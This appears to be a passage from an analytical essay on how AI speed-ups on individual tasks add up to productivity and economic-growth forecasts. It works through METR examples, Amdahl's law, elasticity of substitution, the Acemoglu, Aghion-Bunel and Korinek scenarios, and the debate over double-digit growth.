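In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI cuts a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each, so daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.67, while the new day's work would take 24 hours without it, a speed-up of 3. METR also assumes that the value of the work is the square root of documents times pull requests, and by that measure the engineer produces 2.24 times as much.

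So the same engineer with the same tool either just reaches the threshold in the working question or falls far short of it, depending on which speed-up is used. The lower one is relevant here because the question covers only the work people did in 2025. METR shows that the increase in value should lie between the two speed-ups when people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. Either condition can fail, and the order can then reverse.

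The gap grows as some tasks come to require almost no effort. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that people do only because AI has made it easy. An analyst who produces 20 charts where two would do can report a very large speed-up.

METR makes the same criticism of Anthropic's 80 percent figure. Anthropic sorted conversations into standard occupational tasks, such as translating written materials, and applied the measured saving to all the time workers spend on each task. Someone who asks Claude to put a paragraph into French may well save 80 percent of the time, but a translator working on a legal contract may save much less, and may never have brought that part of the job to Claude.

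Checking AI's output also takes up a share of the time saved, and that share could grow as AI produces more. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate that non-technical staff at the company would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents wrote.

### Physical work

For manual jobs, the evidence is more about what robots can do than about how much time they save. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34 percent of working hours. They can do most of these tasks only in limited settings, and they are cheap enough to compete with people in just 0.3 percent of job tasks. Driving and warehouse work are the most promising. In nursing and general repairs, robots can do little of the work even under highly controlled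 conditions.

For now, it is fair to assume a speed-up of one, meaning no time saved, for nearly all hands-on work. The speed-up for a task could jump to ten or more as soon as a reliable, cheap robot can do the whole task, because people would then only need to supervise and maintain the robot.

AI already speeds up some of the programming behind robots. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 tasks with a robot dog that teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had attempted in August 2025. Claude worked alone and was about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. A language model that can steer a robot dog still can't do manual work such as rewiring a kitchen, and Ilie and colleagues stress that robotics is far from solved.

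### From five speed-ups to one figure for a job

Estimating the effect on a whole job means combining speed-ups for its separate tasks. Take an invented grants officer at a charity who works 40 hours a week. Suppose that good measurements exist for five of the officer's tasks:

| Task | Hours without AI | Speed-up | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and reports | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Summarising applications | 6 | 6 | 1 |
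| Analysing budgets | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Answering routine emails | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Completing forms | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **All five** | **24** | **3** | **8** |

The combined speed-up is total hours before divided by total hours after, which is 24 divided by 8, or three. Averaging the five speed-ups, weighted by their hours, gives 3.7, which is too high because large speed-ups save less time than they seem to. For instance, raising the speed-up for summaries from four to six saves the officer only another half hour.

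The other 16 hours are spent on meetings, phone calls and visits to applicants, for which there are no measurements. If AI sped these up as much as the rest, the whole job would also go three times as fast. If it made them 1.5 times as fast, the week's work would take 18.7 hours, for an overall speed-up of 2.1 times. If it didn't speed them up at all, the work would take 24 hours, for an overall speed-up of 1.7 times.

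In 2025, Anthropic assumed that AI gives no gain on unmeasured tasks. This is probably a little too cautious, since AI can at least take the minutes of a meeting. Assuming that unmeasured tasks gain as much as measured ones is a worse mistake, because researchers and users both tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most. For this officer, an estimate between 1.7 and 2.1 seems reasonable.

That still assumes the measurements included checking time, and measurements from conversation logs don't include it. Four hours of checking a week would lower the cautious figure from 1.7 to 1.4. To meet the threshold in the working question, the officer would have to finish the week's work in 13 hours and 20 minutes. The five measured tasks and the checking would take 12 hours, leaving 80 minutes for the meetings, calls and visits that used to take 16 hours.

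## Adding up task speed-ups when some steps stay slow

The calculation for the grants officer also works for a whole economy. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all working time *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. An hour's worth of the old work now takes (1 − *s*) of an hour for the unchanged part and *s*/*k* of an hour for the faster part. Dividing one by that total gives output per hour as a multiple of what it was before:

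> output per hour = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if part of it has to run in sequence.

| Share of work time that gets faster | Speed-up | Output per hour | Share of hours then spent on slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Half | 10 | 1.8 | 91% |
| Half | Unlimited | 2 | 100% |
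| 90 percent | 10 | 5.3 | 53% |

If AI speeds up half of the work tenfold instead of threefold, output per hour rises by only about a fifth. Extending the tenfold speed-up from half of the work to 90 percent of it nearly triples output per hour. Forecasters should therefore focus more on how much of the work AI can speed up than on how large the speed-up is.

### What a yes would mean for output

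The first row of the table shows the case where the answer to the working question is only just yes. Half the work takes a third of the time and the rest takes as long as before, so output per hour rises to 1.5 times its old level. Over a decade, that is growth of about 4 percent a year, roughly twice the usual American rate but far below the output threshold of 10 percent. So someone can expect a yes without expecting explosive growth.

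The 4 percent figure applies only if the other half of the work gets no faster. If that half sped up by the ordinary 2 percent a year until the end of 2036, output per hour would reach about 1.76 times its 2025 level, which is growth of a little over 5 percent a year.

Total output then depends on where the freed workers go. Suppose an economy uses 50 hours of office work and 50 hours of hands-on work, and always needs what the two produce in the same proportion. If office work becomes three times as fast, the old output takes about 67 hours. To use all 100 hours and produce one and a half times as much, the economy needs 25 hours of office work and 75 hours of hands-on work. Half of the office workers would have to become carers, cooks or electricians. If none of them did, total output would stay the same, and output per hour would rise only because people were working less or had lost their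 jobs.

### When cheap work can replace slow work

So far, we have assumed that people do tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, when one task gets cheaper, people do more of it relative to the others. The elasticity of substitution between two tasks measures how readily they do this. It is the percentage by which people do more of one task, relative to the other, when its relative cost falls by one percent.

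A language school might spend half its hours writing exercises and half giving live lessons. If exercises become one percent cheaper relative to lessons, and the school then uses two percent more of them per lesson, the elasticity of substitution is 2. Students then learn from exercises some of what they used to learn from a teacher. In a care home where the two tasks are writing notes and washing residents, the elasticity is close to zero, because writing more notes can't replace washing.

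Writing σ for the elasticity, and letting workers move freely between the tasks, the slow-step formula becomes:

> output per hour = (s × k^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is the original formula. (At exactly σ = 1 it turns into k^s.) When half the work gets faster, it gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
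| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.5 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is below one, the slow task limits total output however fast the other becomes. At one or above, there is no such limit, because people can keep replacing slow work with fast work.

For a threefold speed-up, though, the elasticity makes little difference. Any value from zero to one gives between 1.5 and 1.7, so the estimate for a case where the answer to the working question is only just yes is fairly safe. The elasticity matters a great deal for forecasts of what near-infinite amounts of thinking would do. It can't change the answer to the working question, because that question covers a fixed list of 2025 work.

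When the elasticity is below one, a task's share of total spending falls as the task gets cheaper, because people buy more of it but not enough to make up for the lower price. This decline shows up in the statistics.

### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones argues that the elasticity is well below one for the economy as a whole, so slow steps will hold back growth for a long time. The rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger are a standard example of a weak link. They stiffened in the cold in 1986 and caused the shuttle to explode, which good parts elsewhere could not prevent.

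Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a person with a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In slides for a talk on the same subject, Jones gives the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

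Jones also points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. AI could likewise help sustain that rate without raising it.

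In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP. Output then rises to (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinite productivity in software would add about 2 percent to output if σ is 0.5, and less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of it would add 50 percent if σ is 0.5, but less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3.

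These gains are much smaller than the slow-step formula would give. Cognitive work is half of all labour in this example, and doing half of all work instantly should at least double output per hour. Most of the difference arises because Jones and Tonetti's calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation would give a gain of about 48 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, even with no extra machines. So the smaller figure is best read as the effect before anyone has changed jobs.

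The case for a low elasticity rests partly on studies of how easily firms swap workers for machines. One review of these studies finds an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because they include firms handing whole tasks over to machines, which makes swapping look easier than it is between tasks. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one. Jones thus used two different values within six months, and the gain from automating cognitive work is more than twice as large with one as with the other.

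Computers offer a more direct test. In the late 1990s, the share of American business income that went to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one would produce such a fall. This is good evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, mostly alongside people, but weaker evidence about machines that could also take over the slow steps.

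Jones and Tonetti also ask how much past growth came from automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Most of that growth therefore depended on machines taking over more of the slow steps, because speeding up the fast ones contributed little by itself.

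This result depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". There are no statistics on which tasks firms had automated in 1950, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which nearly eliminates the finding. Changing the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 also lowers the lost growth to 57 percent. The general point about slow steps is plausible without this exercise, but the 87 percent figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

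### Two forecasts from one formula

Two widely quoted forecasts from 2024 add up task savings more simply. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, both multiply four numbers:

> productivity gain = share of GDP in tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks where using AI pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, the economic result that a small cost saving on one task raises productivity by the saving times the task's share of GDP. The sum is easy to do because the elasticity of substitution doesn't affect the result when savings are small, but the formula is only an approximation when they are large.

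MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two groups of inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

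The estimates differ most in the share of tasks that AI could affect, which accounts for a factor of three in a tenfold gap. Acemoglu used a study that assessed, task by task, where language models could save significant time. Aghion and Bunel preferred one based on the abilities each job requires, which finds that AI could affect far more work. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* falls between the two, with 40 percent of labour income exposed to AI.

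The share of tasks for which AI is worth buying matters almost as much. Acemoglu uses 23 percent, which comes from a study of computer vision tasks at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel use the same study but assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent within a decade. Their estimate is better, because a ten-year forecast shouldn't assume that AI never gets cheaper.

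The cost savings come from early chatbot trials. Acemoglu averaged the 40 percent from Noy and Zhang's writing trial with a 14 percent gain in customer service. Aghion and Bunel used a later, higher figure for customer service and added a 56 percent gain from a programming trial. Both averages mix time savings with increases in output per hour.

Better evidence on speed raises the estimates less than one might expect. The discounted survey answers from METR suggested that AI roughly doubled the speed of technical workers' tasks in early 2026, a saving of 50 percent. Using that saving in both calculations, with nothing else changed, raises Acemoglu's result to 1.2 percent and Aghion and Bunel's to 8.6 percent. A middling update might assume that 40 percent of work is exposed, that half of that work is worth doing with AI, and that AI saves half the cost. That gives 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.57,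 or about 6 percent over ten years. This figure is cautious because it holds the speed-up from AI at its early 2026 level and counts only work that looked exposed in 2025.

Korinek and colleagues provide new inputs for the years to 2030, in scenarios to which they assign no probabilities. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the work people do, performs 40 percent of that work, and cuts the cost of each piece it performs by 36 percent, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale they use. With labour at 60 percent of GDP, the productivity gain is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The median answers in their survey of 10,980 American adults imply a similar gain. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of all labour tasks at a little over twice the speed, and productivity rises by 13 percent. Even that would fall short of the threshold in the working question, though several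 years would remain to reach it. The scenarios leave out advances in robotics, which is one reason they stop at 2030.

If AI made half of all work three times as fast, that work would save two-thirds of its labour cost. Treating shares of hours and of GDP as the same, the 2024 formula then gives a productivity gain of 0.50 × 0.67 × 0.57, or about 19 percent. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is roughly a third of that, and Acemoglu's is roughly a thirtieth. If 60 percent of work is exposed and AI is profitable to use in 80 percent of that, the top of Aghion and Bunel's range, AI would reach 48 percent of all work. Even a threefold speed-up on all of it would fall just short of the half needed for a yes.

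The formula leaves out some of AI's possible effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but omits the most important ways AI could affect it. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate excludes AI's help in producing new ideas, which could include ideas for speeding up tasks now thought to be out of AI's reach.

### Removing the slow steps

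Steps that are slow now can speed up later if machines take them over. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they have taken over most of the tasks that still needed people in 1950. Automating the same share of work also adds more to output when fewer slow steps remain. If AI does its tasks ten times faster, extending it from 50 to 70 percent of work raises output per hour from 1.8 to 2.7 times its original level. Extending it to 90 percent raises output per hour to 5.3 times that level, and extending it to all work raises it to 10 times.

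Since 1950, firms have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, machines would take over about 17 percent of today's human work by the end of 2036. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent a year, they would take over 37 percent. Reaching half would require more than 6 percent a year, between three and four times the historical rate. This comparison sets the bar a little too high, because a yes requires only a threefold speed-up, not full automation. Still, a forecaster who expects a yes should be able to explain why automation would accelerate so much.

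Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the old rate is a poor guide because earlier machines each did one kind of job, whereas AI systems now carry over what they learn from one task to another. It predicts that robots will match a typical human worker at general labour around 2030. After that, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks would hardly matter, because the remaining bottlenecks, such as energy, would mostly not involve human labour.

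Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergartens and sitting up with confused dementia patients for at least several decades. In their model, growth explodes once no essential task needs a person, so they disagree with Bayesian Investor mainly about robots. Bayesian Investor extends the trend in software and other cognitive benchmarks to physical work, with little direct evidence that the trend applies there, and robots can so far compete with people on cost in only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Robots look unlikely to take over such work by 2030, but they may well do so in less than several decades.

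Slow steps also attract investment, because as everything else gets cheap, whoever can speed up the one task that holds up production, for example with better robot hands, stands to earn a great deal. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that Jones and Tonetti's model misses this, because new ideas in it improve all tasks in a fixed pattern and nobody can aim research at the worst bottleneck. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models something similar. When tasks can't easily replace one another, investment flows towards those where AI has little data to learn from, and automation keeps spreading. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a recent growth model by Davidson and colleagues allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads fast enough. But some steps, such as overnight care on a dementia ward, take a fixed amount of time however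 much a firm spends.

Firms can also redesign the work so that they no longer need the slow step. Aghion and Bunel recount that when factories first bought electric motors, they kept the layout of the water mill, with machines lined up along one central shaft. Productivity jumped only in the 1910s, once each machine had its own small motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work. According to the *‘tech economics’ directory* on gwern.net, today's firms have the same problem because they use people as the basic building block of every process. Adding AI to such a process speeds up individual steps but doesn't change the handovers between them.

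The grants officer had 80 minutes left in the week for 16 hours of meetings, calls and visits. No software will make a visit twelve times as fast, but the charity could redesign the work to fit the time. It could give small grants automatically to everyone who meets a published rule, and visit only one applicant in twelve. The question would then be whether the grants were still as good.

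## Working out what faster work would do to economic growth

Few people can picture what 15 percent growth a year would mean. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate needed to get there.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
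| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

An economy that grows 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. At 16.6 percent a year, a household living on $80,000 would be living on $800,000 after 15 years, if everyone shared equally in the gains.

A growth claim should also state how long the growth lasts. An economy could cross the output threshold in one year and then slow down, so predicting that it will cross the threshold is a much weaker claim than predicting a decade of such growth.

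### How AI use turns into GDP

Korinek and colleagues, in a working paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, start by calculating the share of paid work that AI does. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect (14 percent in mid-2026, by their estimate) by how often people use AI for those tasks (10 percent), which gives about 1.4 percent of all work. In their model, both numbers then rise along S-shaped curves. The model has no robots, and AI affects only cognitive jobs (management, the professions, sales and office work), which make up 62 percent of employment.

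AI lowers the cost of the work it does, which raises productivity. It also raises demand for capital, because firms need computers and power supplies instead of workers for the tasks AI does alone. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, and the extra capital adds more to GDP than the productivity gain does.

The results therefore depend heavily on how easily the economy can build more capital, which nobody has measured well. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for it. If the stock grew by only 1 percent, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP would shrink from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher.

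In the model, innovation adds little to AI's effect on growth. AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so a bigger economy does more research, but new ideas get harder to find. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. This is partly because the model assumes that new ideas make workers better at everything they do but don't automate anything, which rules out feedback from AI research to better AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound.

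The last part of the model covers the workers whom AI displaces. Firms would keep everyone if pay in cognitive jobs fell immediately to a low enough level, but in the model pay closes only half the gap to that level each year, so firms lay people off. The displaced workers look for both cognitive and other work, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In the model, a cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is normally 17 percent as effective as a search for cognitive work, and only 4 percent as effective in the extreme scenario.

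How many people lose their jobs depends largely on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if pay were fully flexible, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay were very rigid, their unemployment would reach 24 percent, and those still employed would earn slightly more than without AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

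| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on work AI does | 1.35 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
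| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Multiplying the first two assumptions gives the share of all work that AI does, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. Thirty percent of all work is almost half of today's cognitive work. This share is then multiplied by the gain per task, so fairly ordinary disagreements about the assumptions produce very different forecasts. Each of the first three assumptions is about two and a half to three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, with the gain per task measured on a logarithmic scale, and together they make the direct gain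 20 times as large.

The next two assumptions mainly affect who receives the money. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that to restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI, the government would have to redistribute about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare.

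The 15 percent growth rate comes from AI taking over cognitive work very quickly. On the model's curves, AI goes from doing about 17 percent of all work to 30 percent during 2029 alone. If the curves continued, AI would take over another 12 percent of all work in 2030, but only 5 percent in 2032 and 3 percent in 2033, because it would be running out of cognitive work. So without capable robots, double-digit growth would probably fade after a few years.

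Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the weak-links model with Tonetti. In that model, output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In both models, it is hard to replace slow tasks with fast ones, so most of the gap between their results probably comes from differences in how quickly machines take over work.

### Why Moll and Imas doubt double-digit growth

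The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas think AI capabilities are already exploding, but they call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They accept that faster growth is possible in theory, since even an undergraduate growth model can produce it once machines replace labour. But they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold for it to happen in practice.

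The first is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy. The price of robots is an obstacle to full coverage. Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, robots will take 40 years to become cheap enough to compete with people in 10 percent of job tasks. Automation does have to be fast for growth to pass 10 percent in some year, but it need not cover the whole economy, because the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with no robots.

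The second is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of each kind of output, weighted by share of spending. Suppose automated services grow by 30 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. While automated services make up half of spending, the economy grows by 16 percent. If falling prices shrink their share to a tenth, it grows by less than 5 percent.

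The rest of the money might go to land, personal care or what the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu call "messy jobs". In *Government is a messy job*, Monge (2026) applies their idea to civil servants, who can hand many tasks to AI but still have to settle conflicts between interests and answer for the result. This shift in spending is probably the best of the five reasons to expect slower growth over decades, but it matters less over a few years. Korinek and colleagues' model includes it, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and still produces 15 percent growth.

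Third, somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario, income from capital is 81 percent higher than without AI, while income from work hardly changes. Owners of capital tend to save more of any extra income than workers do, and unemployed people cut their spending, which can cost other people their jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave out this last effect, so their extreme scenario may overstate output. Governments can respond to weak demand with transfers, and central banks can lower interest rates, so weak demand looks more likely to cause a bad recession along the way than to hold growth down for 15 years.

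Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the economy's value. A single attack would need to be enormous to affect growth much, because an economy growing by 15 percent a year makes up a 5 percent loss in about four months. Repeated attacks could slow growth more, especially if banks and hospitals responded by disconnecting their AI systems. On its own, the risk of cyberattacks is a weak reason to expect growth of only 4 to 5 percent.

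The fifth assumption is that AI automates research and technology improves explosively as a result. A few years of double-digit growth don't require this, since the extreme scenario reaches that rate with almost no contribution from new ideas. Keeping growth that high after AI has taken over most cognitive work probably would require it.

Moll and Imas's list fairly describes what a lasting growth explosion would require, but a single year of growth above 10 percent would require less. The best argument against such a year is the speed it requires. In the extreme scenario, firms go from using AI for about 1 percent of all work to using it for 30 percent in three and a half years. That is a good reason to doubt 15 percent growth by 2030. But "extremely unlikely" seems too confident for a window of 10 to 15 years, since the burst could come at any time within it.

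Moll has also bet on this view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three people including the philosopher William MacAskill. Moll's side loses if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a rebound from a slump doesn't count. At those odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if its probability is above 20 percent. The bet therefore suggests that Moll's estimate is below 20 percent, but it doesn't show how far below. The bet's threshold is also higher than the output threshold, and its deadline is three years earlier than the working question's.

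### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why AI could make growth about ten times as fast. The economy could expand its AI workforce very quickly, a larger AI workforce would produce more ideas, and output would jump during automation. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario relies almost entirely on the third.

A hypothetical example shows how fast an AI workforce could grow. Suppose robots can do every job, including building more robots. Each robot costs $100,000 and produces $60,000 of output a year, and one in ten wears out each year. If owners reinvest a third of the output, each robot pays for a fifth of a new one every year. After worn-out robots are replaced, the number of robots grows by 10 percent a year, and so does output. If a robot cost half as much, output would grow by 30 percent a year.

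New ideas would speed this up further. Doubling the number of workers and machines should roughly double output, and if the extra workers also make discoveries, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. If some of the discoveries make robots cheaper, growth gets faster every year, as in the example.

Slow steps don't necessarily prevent growth from accelerating. In GATE, the model that Potlogea and Ho describe, growth passes 30 percent a year once machines do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, close to Korinek and colleagues' 0.5, and growth typically still accelerates with much stricter bottlenecks. But with its standard settings, GATE produces a massive acceleration within its first five simulated years, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible".

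The strongest recent version of the argument, a growth model by Davidson and colleagues that Korinek also co-authored, adds the missing research loop. In this model, research can set off explosive growth despite bottlenecks. The model behind the Anthropic Institute's scenarios leaves out that loop, so the small contribution from innovation in those scenarios is not evidence against explosive growth driven by research.

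In the debate that Asterisk published, Besiroglu also pointed out that growth probably sped up after the invention of farming, and that it is much faster now than before the Industrial Revolution. This is a good reason to doubt that the growth rate of the past 150 years is fixed. The same history is weaker support for 30 percent growth, because industrialisation took generations and added only a few percentage points to annual growth.

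Physical work is the main obstacle to an early explosion. The robots in the example could multiply only because they did every job needed to make more robots, including mining, construction and repairs. Anthropic estimates that each year, robots become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, by the end of 2036 they would be able to do less than a fifth of the physical work they can't do now, and they would still have to become cheap. Better AI could speed this up, and people who expect an explosion think it will. If it doesn't, a full explosion before 2037 looks unlikely, though cognitive work alone could still produce a burst of growth.

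### Why GDP can miss faster work

Suppose AI lets the bookkeeper do each shop's accounts in a third of the time, and competition cuts the fee by two-thirds. Each shop still needs only one set of accounts, so after adjusting for prices, statisticians record the same amount of bookkeeping as before, and real GDP doesn't change. It rises only if the bookkeeper uses the spare hours to produce something else, and it rises less if that work is something like childcare, where output per hour grows slowly.

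Statisticians may also miss part of a fall in prices. According to Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy*, spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Statistics that ignored improvements in quality would show growth much closer to 140 percent.

GDP can fall when people replace paid services with free ones. Someone who writes a simple will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer still gets the will, but GDP falls by the lawyer's fee. GDP also mostly leaves out help with children's homework or a household budget.

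GDP can also overstate what AI contributes now and understate how far its benefits spread later. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP includes huge spending on data centres before they have made anyone more productive. Companies often treat the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense, so the statistics don't record it as investment.

Mismeasurement could easily hide the difference between 3 and 4 percent growth, but it would have to be far worse than it is now to hide 10 percent growth. Time records are better evidence than GDP of whether work has become faster, because they would show the bookkeeper's saved hours whatever happened to the fee.

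### The American economy in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 percent in three months (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The annual rate was 2.2 percent in the second quarter and only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so one strong quarter doesn't show much. The first official estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent, and the 0.9-point revision was more than twice the boost that AI gives annual growth by 2030 in the modest scenario.

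Much of the growth comes from building AI. In the first estimate, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent, according to Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) links to a report that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to growth over the year to September. But chip imports reduced measured growth and data centres squeezed out home building, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

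This boom is a poor measure of how much faster people are working. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that by mid-2026 AI had raised productivity by only about 0.3 percent in total.

The GDP figures also put a rough limit on recent productivity growth. Output grew at an annual rate of about 3.2 percent over the second and third quarters together. Output per hour can't have grown faster than that unless people worked fewer hours, and unemployment of 4.2 percent in June gives little reason to think they did. Even that limit is below the 4 to 5 percent a year that a narrow yes to the working question would produce. Economists have argued over much smaller numbers. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, which Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a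 year from 2020 to 2029.

The labour market shows no clear effect either. According to Fortune (2026), Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and co-author of the scenarios, found that unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not worsened relative to other workers.

None of this rules out the extreme scenario, because all three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and barely differ until after 2027. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly capabilities, use and productivity are rising. The share of work people do with AI is the most useful measure to follow, because in the extreme scenario it reaches about 17 percent by the start of 2029, before most of the growth has happened.

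### Which thresholds can come first

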